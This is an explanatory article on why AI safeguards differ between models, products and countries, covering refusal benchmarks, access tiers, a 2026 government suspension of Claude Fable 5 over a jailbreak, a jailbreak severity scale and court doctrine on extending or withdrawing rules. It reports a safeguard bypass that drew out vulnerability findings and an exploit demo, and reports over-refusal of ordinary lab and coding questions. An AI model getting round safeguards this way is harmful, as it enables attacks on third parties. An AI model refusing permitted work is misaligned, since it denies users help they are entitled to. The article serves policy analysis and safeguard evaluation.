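# Uneven AI safety safeguards: extending the stricter standard or withdrawing it

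## Uneven AI safeguards and the two ways to even them out

An AI safeguard is a measure that limits what an AI system will do or who may use it. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use safeguards to make it harder for people to get help with weapons, cyberattacks or the abuse of others. These safeguards are uneven. Two systems of similar ability may handle the same request differently because different companies built them, because one runs in a phone app and the other in a service for programmers, or because their users live in different countries. People who object to such a difference can ask for the stricter safeguard to be extended to every system or removed from the system that has it.

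Safeguards are usually compared between deployments. A deployment is one model that a company offers in one product or channel to one group of users. A single model often has several deployments, and their safeguards can differ.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. During training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and it then tends to decline them in every product that uses it. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, also keeps this tendency, but anyone with a copy can train it out.

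A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one used with Claude Fable 5. The company's tests indicated that this model could give a malicious person significant uplift, meaning it could add significantly to what they could do without it. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities. A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one (a false positive). As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and at launch this margin covered almost all of biology. The company retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its own tests the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular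 design still go to the weaker model.

Access rules govern who may use a system, or who may use it with fewer restrictions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and computer security, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted scientists and security staff.

With monitoring, a company searches usage records for signs of past misuse and closes the accounts responsible. OpenAI did this after hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, as Digital Trends reported in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*. Monitoring reduces users' privacy because someone has to keep the records. Anthropic has built a version of monitoring for business customers in which the customer stores the data and, by default, does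 any human review.

### Where the differences arise

Safeguards sometimes differ between models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which a researcher asked six models the same question about saponin, a substance that laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient's sample so that microbial DNA is easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5, from the same company, and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded the best open-weight answers at 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%. The refusal cost about half as much as the cheapest complete answer. One question is thin evidence, and the researcher had seen Claude's safeguards fluctuate even within a single release. Still, the refusal burdened a scientist with an ordinary laboratory question, who had to take it to another model.

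Safeguards also differ between products or groups of users. The difference between Fable and Mythos is planned. Another, which appears unplanned, arose in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make undressed images of real women and children. On the social network X, making or editing images with Grok began to require a paid subscription. The standalone Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

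The same affair produced a difference between jurisdictions. Five days later X announced that it would block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal, while users elsewhere would keep the feature. The gap between products also remained. Kurtenbach found in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) that on the morning after the announcement, free users could still use the editing tool through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app.

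Researchers who have compared many models at once have found large gaps. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a study from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, put 542 biology questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Experts wrote 398 of the questions as ones that a model should refuse to the general public, and 144 as harmless ones that it should answer. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ran from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That range includes old and weak models, so it exaggerates the difference between systems of similar ability. A fairer comparison comes from four leading models that the researchers tested again on 2 July 2026:

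| Model | Developer | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 52.3% |

Safeguards also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the dangerous questions, while most of the larger Claude models refused more than 90%. The test used plain requests without jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). It recorded only whether a model gave the substance of an answer, not how much the answer would help anyone.

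The gaps also change over time. A few weeks before the July test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused only about 46% of the dangerous questions. At first the refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all of them came from a block outside it, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier without changing the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions and Grok 4.7 about 80%. They differed more on the harmless questions, where Grok answered at least 97% and Opus 57%.

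### Extending, withdrawing, or keeping the difference

Extending a safeguard means applying the stricter measure to the deployments that lack it, while withdrawing one means removing or loosening that measure until every deployment matches the laxer one. Lawyers and philosophers call these levelling up and levelling down. xAI could have extended its first restriction in January by requiring a subscription for the standalone app as well, or withdrawn it by restoring free image-making on X.

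Both remedies are based on the assumption that the difference is a fault. A third option is to keep the difference because there is a good reason for it. BioTIER includes 149 questions about dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and recommends that models refuse to answer them for the public but answer them for verified researchers. The questions are the same, but answering is less risky when the company knows who is asking. Anthropic's access programme for Mythos is based on the same reasoning.

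A reason has to fit the difference it is meant to justify. According to the notice that Opus 5.5 showed the researcher who asked the saponin question, the model has stronger safeguards because it is more capable. That is sensible as a general policy, but it does little to justify refusing this question, which freely downloadable models answered well. If a reason justifies only part of a difference, the company can keep that part and even out the rest.

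### Why "up" and "down" mislead

Equal pay is a familiar example of this choice. When a woman earns less than a man for the same work, the employer can equalize their pay by raising her wage or cutting his. Higher pay makes a worker better off, and the employer bears the cost, so the man clearly has the better terms. Cutting his wage would give the woman equality but no more money.

The benefits and burdens of a safeguard mostly fall on different people. Users of the system lose answers, time or privacy, while the safeguard protects others, most of whom may never use the system. Stronger protection for them therefore means less access and freedom for users. Someone who says that standards should "go up" has already chosen to count the interests of the people protected rather than those of users.

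In the Grok case, the block restricts the person typing the request and protects the person in the photograph, who may be in another country. Rachel Morrogh, who heads the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said in the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* that users in countries without the block could presumably still alter pictures of people in countries with it. A block in Ireland restricts users there, so it does not protect an Irish woman from a user abroad.

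A safeguard sometimes burdens the people it is meant to protect. Digital Trends noted that Claude's restrictions had reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If so, part of the burden fell on the public the safeguard was meant to protect. In other cases the user is the person protected. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models an account by someone hurt in a fight, 30 times in each channel. Through the raw developer interface, the connection programmers use, no model ever asked whether the user was safe. Every model asked at least some of the time in one of its apps. The study used a single scenario, and the apps ran different model versions from the developer interface, so the product may not fully explain the difference. Still, a question about safety is almost no burden to the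 user. The reasoning behind equal pay therefore nearly applies to protections of this sort, and extending them is an improvement for nearly everyone.

A company can also lighten the burden of a safeguard and keep most of the protection, which "up" and "down" don't describe because they suggest a single scale from lax to strict. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, found almost no relation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how easily adversarial prompts draw harmful answers from it. The evidence from biology is more mixed. Marshall and colleagues found that the models that refused dangerous questions most often also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, answered only 76.3% of the harmless set, while most models answered more than 98%, but its mistakes clustered in topics close to the dangerous ones. The two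 rates can also move separately. When Gemini's refusals jumped, the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. SecureBio found that the share of harmless questions Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a week, while its refusals of dangerous ones barely changed.

### An example: the chat app and the developer interface

A hypothetical company sells one language model in two ways. The public uses it through a chat app, and programmers use it through a developer interface that lets them build the model into their own software. Anyone with a payment card can open a developer account. Only the chat app has a biology classifier, so a nursing student who asks the app how a snake venom lowers blood pressure gets a refusal. A programmer who sends the same question through the developer interface gets an answer.

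| Who | If the company extends the classifier to the developer interface | If the company withdraws the classifier from the app |
|---|---|---|
| App users with harmless biology questions | No change; the false positives continue | Gain answers |
| Programmers, and their customers, with harmless biology questions | Lose some answers | No change |
| Someone seeking help with a weapon | Loses the unguarded route | Gains a second and easier route |
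| The public | Gains protection | Loses whatever protection the app's classifier gave |
| The company | Pays to check more requests and may lose customers | Saves that expense and risks blame for misuse |

Suppose the developer interface receives 10,000 harmless biology questions a day and one dangerous one, and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless questions and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Extending the classifier to this interface would block 200 harmless requests a day and stop the dangerous one on nine days out of ten. Blocking so many more harmless requests than dangerous ones may be justified if any of the dangerous requests it stops could have led to an epidemic. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked.

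Which remedy counts as an improvement depends on who complains. If the nursing student objects that programmers get better treatment than she does, extending the classifier removes the inequality but leaves her exactly where she was, like a woman who complains of unequal pay and whose employer responds by cutting the man's wage. Withdrawing the classifier would get her question answered. Someone who fears an attack and has noticed the unguarded interface wants the classifier extended. For that person, withdrawing it would make matters worse, even though it would also end the inequality.

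The company currently has no good reason to keep the difference in safeguards, because it knows no more about the programmers who use its developer interface than about its app users. It would have a good reason if it opened that interface only to hospitals, universities and drug companies whose identity and work it had checked. The student would still get a refusal, but the company could then explain why.

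## When two AI systems are alike enough to need the same safeguards

The chat app and the developer interface in that example are easy to compare, because both offer one model to anyone with a payment card. Most real systems differ in several respects at once, and a developer can nearly always name some difference that seems to justify a stricter or laxer safeguard. A comparability test checks whether the justification holds. It has four steps:

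1. Name the comparator, the other deployment that serves as the yardstick.
2. Compare what the two models can do in the area of concern when their safeguards are off.
3. Compare who can use each deployment and how much the company knows about them.
4. Check whether the difference in safeguards is in line with the difference in risk.

Whether a model's safeguards seem too strict often depends on which model it is compared with. Claude Fable seems tightly restricted compared with Mythos, a nearly identical model for vetted users, but the same restrictions seem like sensible precautions when the comparison is with an older model that could not help with a serious attack.

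Evaluators should turn safeguards off when comparing capability, because otherwise a powerful model that refuses every dangerous request would look weak and seem to need no safeguards. Risk, however, depends on what people can get from the deployment as it stands. The difference in risk must also concern the danger that the safeguard addresses. For example, a model's skill at hacking is no reason for it to refuse questions about toxins.

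### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers use these thresholds. A developer identifies a serious risk, decides what level of ability would trigger extra precautions, and tests its models against that level. It adds safeguards once a model reaches the threshold and could enable serious harm without them. The Forum is an industry body, and each of its member companies has published such a framework covering advanced cyberattacks.

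OpenAI applied such a threshold on 5 November 2026, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. They had also used it to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

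OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorized work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The same day, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in that tier. The customers were of the same kind, so the most likely reason for the difference is the models' abilities. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the narrow release to concern that the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused. OpenAI planned to admit the remaining approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, so the difference was meant to be temporary.

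Thresholds are an imperfect measure of how alike two models are. Ability rises gradually, so two models that are almost equally dangerous can get very different safeguards because one falls just short of the threshold. Each company also writes its own framework, so one company's "High" may not match another's. A threshold can explain why a company treats two of its own models differently, but comparing models from rival companies requires a common test.

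### Vetted users

Knowing who the users are can also justify looser safeguards, as with Mythos and Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for security researchers. According to OpenAI, the programme's classifiers refuse fewer requests from approved defenders to look for vulnerabilities, analyse malicious software or check that a repair works. The classifiers still block activity such as stealing credentials.

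The Decoder describes three tiers of access at OpenAI at the time of GPT-5.5. The public model had standard restrictions, a middle tier had looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorized penetration testers, had the fewest restrictions. By then OpenAI was already extending its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

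SecurityBrief UK reports that these users face stricter verification and monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals, and individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security. This is sensible because a thief who takes over an approved account also gets the looser model. Counting only refusals would make GPT-5.5-Cyber look like the laxest of the three versions, because it would leave out the identity checks that replace some of its filters.

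Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an even clearer case. Like the 5.1 versions, they are one model, so any difference between them must depend entirely on who uses them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable into four categories. It prohibits ransomware, the sabotage of power or water systems and other uses that help attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Professionals do this work every day, and they differ from criminals in their identity and authorization. Anthropic says it expects to block such requests on Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Its classifiers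 are not meant to block "benign" requests, such as debugging and fixing known flaws, but sometimes do so by mistake.

Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. Anthropic's account of what Fable should block therefore already included a comparison with rival companies' models, and that comparison was central to its dispute with the US government in June 2026.

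### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards and notified Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The finding reached the government partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

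On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the models off the market. Accounts of this warning conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the administration had given no earlier sign of concern, and they report a 90-minute deadline. According to a column on techyes, a White House official told Politico that the administration had begged the company "for hours".

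Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. It now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. By 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

Americans lost access because of how US law defines an export. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to a controlled item inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A licence therefore had to cover a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*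 concludes that a complete shutdown was the only practical way to comply on a cloud service shared by people of every nationality.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that his reason was officials' fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

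An administration official gave further reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government, which had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Both accounts can be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

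The official spoke of Mythos, although Amazon had tested Fable. The two products share a model, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos. Officials maintained that the bypass did unlock dangerous capabilities. Bessent was leading the government's response largely because of the damage that attacks with Mythos could do to the financial system. The concern was bipartisan. Steptoe notes that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

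Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's vetting. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations for Mythos and that Anthropic later told officials of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news accounts named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If access rules justify Mythos's looser safeguards, doubts about who gets access weaken that justification.

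### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also said that narrow jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

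The company then tested its claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake in the result, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the two weeks after the order.

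Many security specialists took the company's side. In an open letter, more than 80 executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to an irony in Anthropic's defence. After months of warning that Mythos-class models were exceptionally dangerous, the company had to argue that ordinary models could do the same things. Both claims can be true, because the underlying model may be far better at hacking than any rival while a particular bypass unlocks only abilities that its rivals share. Anthropic's defence depends on the bypass being limited in this way, and evidence about a handful of vulnerabilities supports that only for the bypass Amazon reported.

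### Applying the test to the order

GPT-5.5 is a natural comparison because the public could use it and Anthropic had named it from the start. The two models were alike on the tasks in Amazon's report, but the model behind Fable was much stronger overall at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable was also open to the public, so it needed stronger safeguards than GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic, Fable had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, along with a requirement to keep customer data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

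The order added a far larger difference, since one model became unavailable while the other stayed on sale. Amazon's finding alone cannot justify that. A fear that the narrow bypass was a sign of a broader weakness could, if that weakness would let people reach abilities that Fable's rivals lacked. The two sides mainly disagreed about how to judge the bypass. Anthropic judged it by what it had produced, while officials seem to have judged it by what it suggested about the safeguards. The government published no evidence of a broader weakness. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

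The ban also fit the stated danger poorly. The Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals, so a Canadian hospital fell under the same ban as a Russian spy agency. Export lawyers doubted that the department had the power to act, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access.

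Some people will suspect that politics explains the difference better than risk does. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Herrera and Nolan describe that dispute as part of the background to the order. The dispute doesn't prove a motive, and the security concerns had sources outside it, including Amazon. Officials could have answered the suspicion by naming a comparable system and explaining why Fable was more dangerous.

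### What changed, and for whom

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). This order makes sense if access rules can replace filters, so that a few government-approved US organizations posed less risk with Mythos than the whole public did with Fable.

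The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes his list of Anthropic's commitments, which were to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

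Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable. It blocks the technique that Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, this weaker model can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a blocked user may still get the answer. On that evidence, the new classifier gave the public very little extra protection from the reported behaviour, while programmers faced more false positives. Its main benefit may have been to show the government that Anthropic could fix a gap in its safeguards quickly.

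Very little of this reached rival companies. The new classifier protects only Fable, and the commitments bind only Anthropic. No order against GPT-5.5 was reported, even though Anthropic had publicly said it could do the same tasks. The closest thing to an extension involved OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small number of government-approved partners. The reason was the model's advanced capabilities, not a jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates its wider release to July. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

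OpenAI's tiers for security researchers cannot count as an extension either, because the company was already expanding them in April. At the end of July, the safety organization FAR.AI still found large differences between the safeguards of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The government withdrew its own restriction, and Anthropic tightened the safeguards of the one model that had attracted attention. As a result, the safeguards of Fable and its rivals differed more than before on the tasks where the models had proved alike. Anthropic called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A letter to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June made the related point that the action concerned a single model but raised questions for AI developers in general.

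### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one when Fable returned and published a fuller draft in July, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

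The level is based on four scores. Capability gain measures how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools would, and breadth measures how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization reflects how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise, for example when no fix is likely soon.

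The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a very similar scale in autumn 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, reported on 9 November that the Forum would test it against different jailbreaks and had invited public comments until 21 December. The Forum has advised against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. In early December 2026, then, it is still a trial version. It renames some of the factors and scores each from 0 to 3:

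| Factor (Anthropic's name, then the Forum's where different) | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth; capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization; ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
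| Discoverability; ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain makes the scale useful for comparing systems, because scoring it requires stating what else an attacker could use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have scored high, since the draft assumes that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

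If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and rank as CJS-0. The scale warrants some caution because Anthropic drafted it just after the government had penalized the company for a finding that Anthropic considered trivial, and the Forum's members are the companies whose models it would rate. Outside scoring would help. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government set up a permanent process to receive reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and adjust its response accordingly.

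The scale is also narrower than the comparability test. It rates one technique at a time, so it can help decide whether a particular incident justifies treating a model differently, but not whether two models need the same safeguards in general. Fable could have a long record of CJS-0 findings and still need stronger protection than GPT-5.5, because a complete failure of its safeguards would make greater abilities available.

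### Whether "others can do it too" excuses everyone

Any developer could make the main argument Anthropic made in June. Suppose three companies each sell a model that can write the same dangerous exploit. Each company can truthfully say that removing its model alone would change nothing, because attackers would use the other two. If a regulator accepts the argument every time, all three models stay on the market and the exploit stays easy to get. Each model's marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond what is already available) is close to zero, even though the three together create a serious risk.

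The problem can also build up over time. If every new model is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one before it, and regulators approve each because 5% is a small gain, attackers will have 63% more help after ten releases than at the start. Both severity scales have this weakness because their baseline moves as new models come out.

The objection is sound, but "others can do it too" is still a good argument against restricting one model while leaving its equals alone. It doesn't show that any of them is safe. Jassy made much the same observation as Anthropic when he told Bessent that every leading company's models concerned him, and he took it as a reason to worry about all of them. Similarity between systems is a reason to treat them alike, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict all of them or none.

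A regulator can limit the argument by deciding which alternatives count. It is fair to measure a new model against published knowledge, ordinary security scanners and copies of open-weight models, because these will remain available whatever a company or government does. A model that its developer could still restrict should not count, because its own safeguards are also in question. Anthropic named eight models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and five of them were its own. Those five show that the ability was not unique to Fable, but Anthropic could have restricted them as well. The US government could have restricted GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.7 supports Anthropic's case best, because it belongs to a Chinese company and a US order could not have switched it off.

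The comparison also requires that the other model can do the same task about as reliably and cheaply, without a jailbreak of its own. A match on one task justifies an exemption only for that task. Under these conditions, the argument holds against recalling Fable 5 over Amazon's finding, but it would not hold if someone found a way to access abilities that only the Mythos class has.

Equal treatment also depends on which jailbreaks are reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. Fable came under scrutiny because its tester's chief executive happened to be talking to the White House that week. A similar flaw in a rival's model could have gone unreported, leaving regulators unable to compare the two systems fairly.

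## How courts and philosophers choose between extending and withdrawing

When a difference in safeguards is unjustified, someone still has to decide whether to extend the stricter standard or withdraw it. Courts have long faced the same choice with underinclusive laws, which give a benefit to one group and wrongly leave out another. Duclos and Roach (1991) pointed out in *Constitutional Remedies as "Constitutional Hints"* that finding a law underinclusive doesn't settle the remedy. A court can restore equality by giving the benefit to everyone or to no one.

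In these cases, courts decide whether to extend or withdraw a benefit such as a pension. A safeguard benefits some people and burdens others, so the legal tests need some adapting before they can be applied to AI.

### The American test

The test that American courts use comes from *Welsh v. United States* (1970), a case about the military draft. Congress had exempted people who opposed all war because of their religious training and belief. Elliott Welsh, who opposed war because of his reading in history, philosophy and sociology, was prosecuted for refusing to serve. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. The leading opinion read "religious" broadly enough to include him. Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the law's wording did not allow that reading, and concluded that the law unconstitutionally favoured religion.

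Harlan wrote that a court in this position can either cancel the benefit for everyone or extend it to the people left out. To choose, the court should measure how strongly the legislature is committed to the "residual policy", the general rule that would apply if the exception disappeared. It should also consider how much extending the benefit would disrupt the rest of the scheme, compared with cancelling it.

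Harlan chose to extend the exemption. Exemptions for religious objectors dated to colonial times, and local draft boards could apply a broader one in their ordinary work. The statute also had a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down part of it. Harlan read the clause as giving courts broad discretion to repair the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted his account of the two remedies in *Califano v. Westcott* (1979). A federal programme paid benefits to needy two-parent families when the father was unemployed, but not when the mother was. All nine justices agreed that this was sex discrimination, but they split five to four on the remedy. The majority extended the benefit. About 300,000 children were receiving it, and stopping it would have hurt people whom Congress plainly meant to help. No party had asked the Court to end the payments.

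The majority also rejected a cheaper extension, proposed by the Massachusetts welfare commissioner, that would have paid families only when the unemployed parent was the main earner. This would have ended payments to some families already in the programme and required a new definition, which the justices thought Congress or the agency should write. They preferred to replace "father" with a gender-neutral word.

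Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the other four, would have stopped the payments and left the matter to Congress. In 1968 Congress had tightened the programme to save money and to exclude families whose main earner still had a job, and extending the benefit brought some of those families back in. Both sides were trying to follow Congress, but the majority relied on the programme's purpose of supporting children, and Powell on the later effort to limit it.

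In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Court explained why cancelling a benefit can count as a remedy. Congress had begun to reduce some retired people's Social Security benefits by the amount of their government pensions. It made a five-year exception for people who had planned their retirement under the old rules. Women qualified automatically, but men had to show that they had depended on their wives for half their support. Congress also provided that if a court struck down part of the exception, nobody would get it.

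Mathews, a retired man who had not depended on his wife, could therefore win his case without gaining any money. The trial court called the clause "an adroit attempt to discourage the bringing of an action". The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could sue because he was claiming a right to equal treatment, not to a particular sum. It reasoned that discrimination can injure people by marking them as inferior, and that taking the benefit from the favoured group can cure that injury. The justices made this point only in deciding whether Mathews could bring the case. They then upheld the exception because it protected people who had reasonably relied on the old law, so nobody lost the benefit.

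The same reasoning appears in a 1931 tax case, *Iowa-Des Moines National Bank v. Bennett*, which Harlan discussed in *Welsh*. A state had taxed some taxpayers more heavily than their competitors. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that either raising the competitors' taxes or lowering theirs would equalize their treatment. But the Court ordered a refund, because it was impractical to make the overcharged taxpayers campaign for higher taxes on the others.

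### *Morales-Santana*: the stricter rule for everyone

*Sessions v. Morales-Santana* concerned American parents whose children were born abroad. An unmarried mother could pass on her citizenship if she had lived in the United States continuously for one year before the birth. Under the law that applied to the case, an unmarried father needed ten years in the country, at least five after he turned 14. Married couples faced the same longer requirement.

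José Morales had moved to the Dominican Republic 20 days before his nineteenth birthday, so he could not have spent five years in the United States after turning 14. His son, Luis Ramón Morales-Santana, had lived in the United States since he was 13. When the government tried to deport Luis after several criminal convictions, he argued that the longer residence requirement for fathers had unconstitutionally denied him citizenship at birth.

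The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) agreed that treating mothers and fathers differently was unconstitutional, but refused to extend the one-year rule to fathers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that extending a benefit is usually the right course, but that everything in this case suggested Congress would have chosen otherwise. The longer requirement covered most children born abroad to one American parent and reflected Congress's view that residence shows attachment to the country. Extending the one-year rule to unmarried fathers would also have left married parents with the longer requirement, which Congress was very unlikely to have wanted. In 1952 Congress considered a one-year rule for all such children but did not adopt it.

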